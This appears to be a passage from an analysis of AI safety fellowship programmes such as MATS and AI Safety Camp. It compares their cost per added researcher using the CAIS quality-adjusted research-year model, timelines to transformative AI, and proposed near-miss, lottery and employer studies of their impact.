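The founders of Apollo and Timaeus describe MATS's effect quite differently. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thinks that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that MATS accelerated it by more than a year, according to a statement Kidd quotes in the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. A year's head start for a team of ten is worth ten research-years, about as much as adding one researcher for a decade. An organisation that would not otherwise exist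 could be worth far more.

At today's price, the roughly 310 MATS fellows from before 2025 would have cost $12.6 million. At the camp's $30,000 per researcher, the same money would add 422 researchers, so MATS would have to provide as much value as 422 new researchers to break even. If MATS added half of its fellows, or 155 people, its other benefits would have to be worth another 267 researchers. Divided among the 31 or so fellows whom Kidd counts as founders, that is nearly nine researchers each. If MATS added only a tenth of its fellows, each founder would have to be worth nearly 13.

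Counting a founder as nine researchers is reasonable for someone who builds an organisation like Apollo, but high for someone who starts a small team inside a company. Co-founders make the figure harder to justify, because an organisation set up by three fellows would have to be worth 27 researchers. The average could still reach nine per founder if one or two organisations turn out to be extremely valuable. The comparison is also a little unfair to MATS, because the camp could not have spent $12.6 million at the same cost per researcher.

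Hobbhahn is well placed to know whether Apollo's founders would have met without MATS, but not whether someone else would have started a similar organisation a year later. AI Safety Camp could also deserve some credit, since its organisers count two founders and four employees of Apollo among their alumni, in a list that Arb Research quotes. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, according to FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team also founded Resolution, so its success will be even harder to attribute to one fellowship.

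Founders are also rare, so an average based on the typical fellow is misleading. An ML4Good organiser who commented on the audit expects the best three people in a bootcamp to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter also suggested that a few fellows may account for much of the impact, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a programme. That is a good reason to doubt claims about a programme's effect on individual careers, but it applies less to new organisations, because even a brilliant researcher may never start one without meeting the right co-founder.

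### Quality-adjusted research years

A count of added researchers ignores how good they are and how soon they start. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, built a model that tries to account for both. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses it to compare four student programmes, and measures their benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

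The expected benefit from one participant is an integral over a 60-year career:

QARYs per participant = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × S(t) dt

- E is scientist-equivalence, the value of an hour of this person's work relative to a research scientist's. CAIS uses 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student, weighted by the chance of becoming each.
- A is research ability relative to the average machine-learning researcher.
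- L is the amount of research done in year t, with 1 for full-time work.
- R is the relevance of the topic. CAIS gives 1 to adversarial robustness, 10 to trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) and 0 to work with little bearing on safety.
- P is productivity relative to the person's peak.
- D is the time discount. Research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today.
- S is the probability that the person is still working in AI.

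CAIS calculates this with and without the programme, and the benefit is the difference. In its simplest example, a $200,000 programme has ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist. The example counts work from year 2 to year 60, without discounting. The programme moves the students from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness, so each gains 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. That is 11.6 QARYs for all ten, or 58 per $1 million.

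| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: a talented scientist funded for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

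In CAIS's model, the cheapest programme is the most cost-effective, ahead even of paying a scientist ten times as able as average to work on trojans. This result depends heavily on judgements about which research is relevant, and CAIS acknowledges that two plausible views could change a programme's benefit a thousandfold. It also describes most of the inputs as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and later adjusted for consistency. One reader asked which inputs came from CAIS's own opinions and which from evidence such as feedback surveys.

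The CAIS model includes none of the eight programmes, and its weights would suit some of them badly. An ARENA graduate who becomes a research engineer would count for a tenth as much as a scientist. Because the model covers only technical research, it would also leave out much of the benefit of ERA, where most fellows in summer 2026 worked on some kind of governance.

Sam Holton, who assessed the camp for Arb Research, tried a rough conversion in the comments. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of quality-adjusted work, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million. After a reader called this much too optimistic, Holton applied the 20% discount, which reduces ten years to about 4.5, and assumed that only half of the researchers become scientists. The result fell to about 75, and Holton added that a three-year delay before people start would halve it again, to about 38. The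 same method gives MATS about 27 if it adds half of its fellows and they start immediately, so the two programmes are much closer on this measure than they were by headcount.

### How a short horizon changes the ranking

Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and argues that every MATS cohort therefore matters. The CAIS model supports part of this argument. The student group ties for last of the four programmes at very low discount rates but ranks first at very high ones, because some of its members are already PhD students and will produce research soon.

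Suppose that half of MATS fellows would not otherwise have become researchers, and that fellows start useful research after one year, compared with three years for camp participants. MATS then costs 2.7 times as much per added researcher. If later research is discounted at CAIS's rate of 20% a year, the camp still produces about 1.7 times as much research per dollar. At 30%, which CAIS also considers plausible, the camp produces 1.3 times as much, and the two programmes are equal at 39%.

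A fixed deadline favours MATS more strongly. The next table shows the cost per useful research-year, without discounting, if research has value only until transformative AI arrives (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did). The figures assume that fellows who would have become researchers anyway start a full year earlier because of MATS.

| Years until transformative AI | Camp, at $30,000 per added researcher | MATS, half of fellows added | MATS, a tenth added |
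|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4,300 | $8,200 | $22,700 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $16,300 | $31,400 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $20,400 | $34,000 |
| 3 | No useful research | $27,200 | $37,100 |

With ten years left, the camp is clearly more cost-effective. MATS overtakes it when less than about 4.7 years are left if half of its fellows are added researchers, or less than about 3.9 years if a tenth are. With three years left, MATS is ahead in both cases because nobody from the camp would have started by then.

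These results depend as much on the difference in starting dates as on the deadline. If people from the camp also needed only one year, they would cost $10,000 per research-year with four years left, half as much as MATS. The best of them probably need less than three years, given that Kairos estimates five to nine months for its own most promising people. A donor who expects transformative AI by 2030 should therefore ask how soon a programme's participants start useful work, rather than assume that participants in expensive programmes start sooner.

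### Successive stages or rivals

Holton agreed with Kidd, in the comments on Arb Research's assessment, that many people go to MATS after the camp, which rules out a clean comparison of the two programmes' costs per researcher. If the same person needs both programmes, cutting one makes the other less effective.

Cost per researcher can mislead when each programme calculates it separately, as a hypothetical example shows. A camp spends $126,000 on 100 people, and eight of them want to continue. Without further training, two of the eight would become researchers. MATS trains all eight for $326,400, and six become researchers. If each programme claims credit for all six, the camp reports $21,000 per researcher and MATS reports $54,400. But together they spent $452,400, or $75,400 per researcher.

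One of the camp's organisers rejects the idea of stages. Established academics and software engineers join the camp, some people attend more than once, and a former project lead may return as an ordinary team member. Judging the camp by how many people go on to MATS would miss those who never needed MATS. This seems a fair objection to simple diagrams of a talent pipeline, but people who attend both programmes are still counted twice.

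Even if the programmes are complements, donors still have to choose between them. Someone with $40,800 can pay for one MATS fellow or, at the camp's marginal cost of roughly $800, about 51 more camp participants. Which would add more, given everything else that already exists, depends on where people get stuck. If there are too few places for people as promising as the 63 or so on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list, recruiting more beginners will probably add fewer researchers than Arb's 5% to 10% implies, because Arb took that share from camps that ran when far fewer people were competing to get in.

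## Comparison groups and employers: what would show that a programme works

All the cost-effectiveness models depend on the share of fellows who became researchers because of a programme. The best way to measure that share is to compare fellows with similar people who did not take part, but none of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit had published such a comparison. The audit covered the eight programmes compared here and nine others, including BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's own fellowship. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live web page.

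| What Thomas-Walters looked for | Programmes that published it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

These counts cover only what programmes publish, and a programme that published none of these things could still be excellent. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results. The investigations may have been good, but applicants, smaller donors and other programmes can't learn from them.

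Thomas-Walters also noticed that the richest organisations tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on at most $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term. According to Kidd, the camp needed an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while well-funded programmes had little reason to pay for one. This is probably right, and suggests funders could get much better evidence by asking for it.

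### Two questions about every placement

Whether a placement adds a researcher to the field depends on what both the fellow and the employer would otherwise have done. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows work in AI safety after 18 months, and 65 would have done so without it. The programme has brought in 15 people. If employers would have filled ten of those 15 posts with equally good candidates, the field has gained five researchers. In general:

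researchers added per fellow = (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s)

Here p₁ is the share of fellows who work in the field, p₀ is the share who would have worked there anyway, and s is the share of the extra posts that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. With these invented numbers and MATS's marginal cost of $40,800, each added researcher costs $816,000. If we ignore the employer's other candidates (s = 0), the figure falls to $272,000, and dividing the cost by p₁ alone gives $51,000.

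The value of s is hard to estimate because the runner-up for one safety job may take another and displace a different candidate there. It depends on whether the last person displaced stays out of the field. If funding or supervision fixes the number of posts, somebody must stay out, and a fellowship can then improve the quality of the field's researchers but not increase their number. Founders create new posts, so this problem applies much less to them.

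### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

To estimate how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. It works as follows:

1. Take a past round in which the programme scored every applicant, and find the score that separated those it admitted from those it rejected.
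2. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
3. Look up fellows and rejected applicants in the same way, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Whoever records the outcomes should not know who got in.
4. Plot the share of people working in AI safety against their application scores, and fit one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it.
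5. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

The lines come from the equation

y = a + b × D + c × x + d × D × x

where y is 1 for someone who works in AI safety and 0 for anyone else, x is their score minus the cutoff, and D is 1 if they got in and 0 if they did not. The gap at the cutoff is b.

For example, suppose a programme admits applicants who score at least 70 points. Among applicants who scored 50, 40% now work in AI safety, and the share rises steadily to 62% just below 70. It jumps to 74% just above 70 and reaches 90% among those who scored 90. The jump of 12 percentage points is the programme's estimated effect on a borderline applicant. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would give a much larger gap, because the fellows were also more able and committed from the start.

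The method assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. The score must have determined who got in, but it does not have to measure talent well. Chan's exercise and the MATS selection analysis both suggest that applications only weakly predict later performance, which makes it more plausible that people with 69 and 71 points are alike.

Such a study would take little time: about 67 hours for 400 people, if looking up each person takes ten minutes. Programmes collected the application data to choose fellows, so Thomas-Walters advises them to get fresh consent or document a legitimate interest, and to hide names from the analyst. In future, they could add a consent box to the application form. Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which people can see their own records and opt out. Kairos hopes programmes will be able to use the database to track their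 impact.

Some near-miss applicants reapply and get in, as the large number of returning applicants at MATS suggests, and this complicates the result. An analyst should keep these people in the rejected group, then divide the gap in outcomes by the difference in attendance rates. If 90% of people just above the cutoff attend and 20% of those just below it eventually do, an outcome gap of 10.5 points implies that attending has an effect of 15 points (10.5 ÷ 0.7).

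Others go to a different fellowship, as yeedrag did when Astra made an offer and MATS did not. The study then measures how much better MATS is than the next-best option. That is the right comparison for a donor deciding whether to fund MATS in particular, but it would understate the value of fellowships as a whole, because two equally useful programmes could each appear to have no effect.

### Why MATS has no single cutoff

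MATS mentors choose their own fellows, so no single score determines admission. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* (2026) covers 575 applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track. Streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth by composite score, 30% in the third-lowest tenth, 2% in the fourth-lowest and 38% in the top tenth. The 30% figure conflicts with MATS's description of this pattern as a strong floor, below which hardly anyone succeeds.

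An earlier stage did have a cutoff, but passing it only let applicants compete for places in the streams. If passing raised their chance of a place by 15 percentage points, a study based on that cutoff would need about 44 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.15²) as one in which everyone above the cutoff got in.

A better option is to compare the last person to get an offer with the next person on each stream's own ranking. Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist, Narita and Pathak (2017) describe methods for combining evidence from many separate cutoffs in centralised school admissions systems such as New York City's, where some schools rank applicants by criteria such as test scores and interviews, and others break ties by lottery. MATS streams also rank applicants by their own criteria, but they are far smaller than schools, and the person one mentor ranks third may be very different from the person another mentor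 ranks third.

The simplest comparison would be between the 63 or so people on MATS's waiting list in summer 2026 and an equal number of fellows, those whom mentors had ranked lowest. The fellows would still be slightly stronger on average, so the comparison would favour the programme. If it found no difference anyway, that would suggest the programme had done little for those fellows.

### How many people a study needs

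Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle. The number of people needed in each group for a simple comparison of two percentages is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of finding an effect that does not exist and 80% chance of detecting one that does. To tell a placement rate of 80% from one of 65%, a study needs about 135 people in each group. It needs about 290 to tell 80% from 70%, and nearly 1,100 to tell 80% from 75%.

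A discontinuity design needs more people because admission and score go together, which makes their effects hard to separate. World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives the multiplier, compared with a randomised trial, as

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between admission and score. In a lottery ρ is zero, so the multiplier is 1. If scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff, ρ² is about 0.64 and the study needs 2.75 times as many people. If scores are spread evenly, ρ² is 0.75 and it needs four times as many. This agrees with IES's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, from the research arm of the US education department, which puts the typical requirement at three to four times.

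The next table shows how many cohorts each programme would need, using the lower multiplier of 2.75 for the discontinuity design.

| Programme | Fellows per cohort | Cohorts to tell 80% from 65% | Cohorts to tell 80% from 70% | Cohorts to tell 80% from 65% with a discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ARENA | 27 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| ERA | 24 | 6 | 13 | 16 |
| PIBBSS | 20 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
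| LASR Labs | 16 | 9 | 19 | 24 |

With three cohorts a year, MATS could recruit enough people in about 16 months. LASR, with two a year, would need 12 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume a straight-line relationship across all applicants, from the weakest to the strongest. Analysts usually avoid this assumption by excluding people far from the cutoff. In some education studies, according to the World Bank, doing so raises the number of people needed to between 9 and 17 times that of a randomised trial. At MATS, that would mean 11 to 20 cohorts.

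Programmes have many more rejected applicants than fellows, which helps a little because a comparison then needs fewer fellows. With four rejected applicants for every fellow, an analyst could use a simple comparison to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 65% with only 76 fellows and about 300 rejected applicants. But the further down the ranking the analyst goes to find those 300, the less they resemble the fellows.

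SPAR is big enough to study by itself, but these percentages don't suit it because many of its fellows are students who can't take a job yet. A better early outcome might be whether someone has a safety job or a place on a full-time fellowship a year later. If 15% of SPAR fellows and 10% of similar applicants did, a study would need about 680 people in each group to detect the difference, or two rounds at SPAR's current size.

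For the smaller programmes, Thomas-Walters recommends pooling. One cohort each from MATS, ARENA, ERA, PIBBSS and LASR comes to about 207 fellows, enough to distinguish an 80% placement rate from a 65% one in a simple comparison. But MATS would dominate the average, which would reveal little about which design works best. If one programme raised placement from 65% to 80% and another from 75% to 80%, showing that the first had the larger effect would take about 580 people in each of four groups (fellows and a comparison group for each programme).

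A study that is too small can also mislead. If 80% of 63 fellows and 70% of 63 people on a waiting list worked in AI safety, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to +25 percentage points. Some readers would conclude that the programme doesn't work, even though the data would be consistent with either no effect or a large one.

### A near-miss study of Dutch research grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this approach to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Reviewers scored the proposals, and everyone above a funding line got the grant. The study compared the two winners closest to the line in each competition with the two closest losers.

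| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 (10 to 16 years later) | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later funding. Neighbouring groups elsewhere in the ranking did not differ significantly, so it is unlikely that the winners were simply better. The effect on later funding seems to be much smaller at some other funders, so the Dutch percentages are a poor guide to the effect a fellowship might have.

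The grant changed careers, but Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications, citations or h-index at the funding cutoff. Similarly, if employers treat MATS or Astra as a mark of quality, more fellows than narrowly rejected applicants could find safety jobs even if the two groups did equally good work. A study of fellowships should therefore look at publications as well as jobs or, better, have experts rate people's work without knowing who attended.

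Part of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Among those who applied, about 25% of the narrow losers and 44% of the narrow winners received it. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have received the grant. By that calculation, their lower application rate accounts for about 5 percentage points of the 16-point gap.

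If MATS turns down a good applicant who then abandons AI safety, a near-miss study will count that loss as a benefit of attending MATS, because it compares acceptance with rejection. Telling rejected applicants how close they came could reduce the problem, as Bol and colleagues suggest for grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes similar proposals for fellowships, such as listing other programmes in rejection emails and letting strong applicants who narrowly miss out skip the first round elsewhere.

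### Urgency, speed and the best fellows

Kidd objects to a long evaluation mainly because the field has little time. MATS's most important results, such as new organisations and leading roles at existing ones, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme. If artificial general intelligence is as close as Kidd expects, evidence from a cohort admitted now might come too late to use.

That objection is reasonable for a new experiment but weak for a study of past applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out in reply. MATS could study past applicants without making anyone wait or requiring mentors to accept different fellows. It has application records for summer 2024, winter 2024–25 and summer 2025. Those cohorts had more than 200 fellows in total, enough to tell 80% from 65% in a simple comparison, and their first 18 months are over.

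A near-miss study can also measure acceleration, which Kidd regards as MATS's main purpose, if it records when people start their first safety job. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40% of near-misses have a safety job after six months, 75% and 60% after a year, 78% and 72% after 18 months, and 80% of both after two years. Comparing the groups only at two years would show no effect. Adding up the gaps over time shows that the average fellow gained nearly two and a half months of work in the field.

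More seriously, a near-miss study estimates the effect on people who barely got in. If a programme runs mostly for its best three people, as the ML4Good organiser believes, the study would leave out the people who matter most. The organiser could not remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who had ended up in the top tenth.

The effect on borderline applicants is useful to a funder deciding whether MATS should grow from 120 fellows to 150, because the extra 30 would be borderline applicants, but it can't settle whether MATS should exist. Comparing rates of rare successes directly would take a very large study. If 10% of fellows and 5% of comparable people founded an organisation or team, detecting the difference would take about 430 people in each group. For founders, the best evidence available is probably detailed case histories, including interviews with co-founders about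 how they met and what they would otherwise have done.

### Lotteries among applicants of similar quality

A lottery would give stronger evidence than any cutoff. If chance decides who gets in, the two groups differ only by luck, so an analyst does not have to assume that near-misses resemble fellows. Some research funders already use lotteries. The British Academy awards its small research grants at random among applications that pass a quality threshold, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended* (2025). It adopted the lottery mainly for simplicity and transparency, and to reduce assessors' work.

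A funder's lottery can also serve as an experiment. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began choosing at random among short-listed applicants in 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used this lottery to compare the output of winners and losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A fellowship lottery of that size would detect only large effects.

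Careers programmes can also run randomised trials. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes Animal Advocacy Careers' trials of a one-hour advice call and a nine-week online course. The organisation published its plans for both studies in advance, but warns that methodological difficulties limit how far readers should trust the results. A call and an online course cost much less than a fellowship, so turning people away at random was easier to justify.

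Kidd doubts that MATS could do the same, because its mentors are volunteers, the best of them want only the best fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. Even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the most important mentors. Kidd also sees limited benefits from the results, such as a better idea of how fellowships compare with academic grants. The commenter who had proposed the trial replied that it could also show which parts of the programme help. For instance, it might show that fellows find more jobs than similar people but not better ones.

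In a tie-breaker design, a programme admits the strongest applicants, rejects the weakest and draws lots for those in between. Kluger and Owen (2021) prove in *Tie-breaker designs provide more efficient kernel estimates than regression discontinuity designs* that, in large samples, a discontinuity design needs about 2.8 times as many people as a tie-breaker design to estimate the effect at the cutoff equally well. The lottery also measures the effect across the whole middle group, whereas a discontinuity design is reliable only at the cutoff.

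MATS could fill 60 of its 120 places in the usual way and allocate the other 60 by lottery among 120 borderline applicants. Three such cohorts would produce 180 people in each group, more than the 135 per group needed to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 65%. To respect mentors' preferences, MATS could ask each mentor to name pairs of applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, then toss a coin to choose between them. Mentors who saw a clear difference between applicants would name no pairs. The study would therefore cover only places where the mentor was indifferent, which are also the places where choosing at random would do the least harm.

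Some programmes could hold a lottery without taking a place from anyone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This can happen when a programme admits only people who meet a fixed standard, as the ML4Good organiser explained in a comment on the audit. Such a programme could admit everyone who meets the standard, then offer its spare places at random to people just below it. It would learn whether its standard is too high, although each extra fellow would cost money and take up a mentor's time.

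Commenters on the audit disagreed about whether a lottery for places would be fair. One felt it would be unfair for the best applicant in a round to lose out by chance, but using the lottery only to break ties would prevent this. Another thought a lottery could be fairer than pretending to know which applicant ranks 120th and which 121st, provided applicants knew the rules in advance, and suggested giving the losers a certificate confirming that they had qualified. If employers trusted the certificate and the losers then did as well as the fellows, that would suggest that most of the benefit of attending comes from the credential.

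One commenter suggested assigning people at random to different programmes, which would be the most direct way to compare designs. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are good candidates because both are remote and part-time, and many applicants would presumably accept either. If 20% of one programme's fellows and 10% of the other's later reached a safety job or a full-time fellowship, about 200 people in each would be enough to detect the difference. The camp has had around 150 participants in an edition, so it could reach that number in two. A similar trial of MATS against a remote programme would be harder to run, because few people who could move to Berkeley for three months would accept random assignment.

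### Would the employer have hired someone as good?

None of these studies can show whether a fellow took a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. Only employers know that, and Thomas-Walters found nothing published on it by any of the 17 programmes. The nearest example came from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which counted 15 placements in which an employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied. Other useful evidence would include how long vacancies stay open and how often employers have to readvertise them.

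The answer depends heavily on the number of qualified applicants. Suppose ability among them follows a bell curve and the employer always picks the best. With 30 qualified applicants, the runner-up is on average 0.43 standard deviations worse than the person hired. With three, the gap is 0.85, and with only one, the post would stay empty without that person. Employers can't assess people perfectly, so the real differences are smaller. If assessments correlate at 0.5 with ability, the gaps halve to about 0.21 and 0.42.

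In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the kinds of people they needed, mostly for technical work. Many talented juniors were entering the field, but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired very selectively and looked for people who needed little guidance. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people but could not get approval for the posts.

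This suggests that supervision limits the number of junior jobs at many employers. If so, another capable junior will mostly replace a slightly less capable one, and s in the formula is high. A fellowship would then add value mainly by making its fellows better, or by turning some of them into supervisors after a few years. MATS ran the interviews itself and describes them as impressions, so they can't be treated as a measurement of s. Still, a training programme has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb its graduates, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

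Employers told MATS that the best evidence of a good candidate was having worked with the person themselves, or a reference from a researcher whose judgement they trusted. This favours MATS and Astra, where an established researcher can watch one person's work for months. ARENA fellows have no research mentor to write such a reference, and a project lead at AI Safety Camp may be a doctoral student whom employers don't know. Remote work is less of a handicap than a junior mentor, since a well-known researcher at SPAR can write a persuasive reference for a fellow they supervised remotely.

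References save employers time and help them avoid bad hires, which is useful even if it adds nobody to the field. A good reference may not require a full fellowship, though. Some of the employers proposed four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others wanted longer programmes, because three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Astra's five months and the MATS extension suit that purpose better than ERA's 10-week programme or a LASR team project, where individual contributions are harder to see.

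The employers also expected that within two to five years AI would reduce demand for juniors who mainly run other people's experiments. They thought research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, would matter more. AI agents have improved a great deal in the year since the interviews, so the change may come sooner than they expected. It would weaken the case for teaching people to code experiments, which is much of what ARENA does, and strengthen the case for programmes where fellows choose their own questions, as at PIBBSS and ERA. But MATS reports from the interviews that junior engineers often accept badly designed code from AI systems uncritically, so a basic technical education still seems useful.

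### Shortages outside junior research

Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that generalists (people who manage projects, run organisations, recruit staff or make grants) are scarcer than researchers. In their experience, a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applications but often only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They counted about seven fellowships for generalists, with around 300 places a year.

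If those numbers are typical, training a generalist adds far more to the field than training another researcher of similar ability, because the employer may have no one else to hire. Kairos and Constellation were announcing their own programme for generalists at the time, and their evidence was hiring experience, anecdotes and about 30 conversations with senior leaders. The shortage also depends on what employers require. The core requirements included strong commitment to the mission and detailed knowledge of the field, and an employer willing to teach that knowledge would find more candidates.

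None of the eight programmes is mainly for generalists, although Astra has had a few places for aspiring field-builders, and Kairos reports that MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. AI Safety Camp may provide more relevant practice than its reputation as a cheap research programme suggests, because its project leads recruit a team and keep it working for three months. Research managers are in particularly short supply, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and they need not be outstanding researchers. MATS, Astra and ERA all employ research managers, so their support staff may be gaining scarcer skills than some of their fellows. Employing research managers also puts fellowships in competition with research organisations for the same people.

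Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026, which makes the question of replacement more pressing. Kairos and Constellation give the same range, probably from the same source, and say the field already has a few thousand researchers. If 2,250 fellows graduated and 80% of them wanted a safety job straight away, the field would need 1,800 openings in a year. A field of 3,000 researchers would have to grow by 60% to provide them, before counting applicants who never did a fellowship. The true number of job-seekers is lower, because some people attend two programmes and others return to a degree or already have a safety job, but many fellows must still be competing with one another.

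Żurek still thinks new programmes could do a lot of good if they recruited more senior people or filled gaps such as AI security. Two existing programmes fit the first suggestion: PIBBSS, which takes researchers with years of training in another field, and ERA, to the extent that it admits experienced lawyers and policy advisers. Part-time programmes could reach people too established to leave a job for three months, although at SPAR and AI Safety Camp they would often work under someone much younger.

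Recruiting experienced people won't help much if employers then turn them away. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who had tried hard to enter the field, and with seven organisation leaders and talent specialists. People who volunteer for such interviews may be unusually frustrated. But if many senior applicants struggle to get in while employers complain of a shortage of senior staff, the applicants may lack knowledge of AI safety, which a short part-time course could teach for much less than a full-time fellowship.
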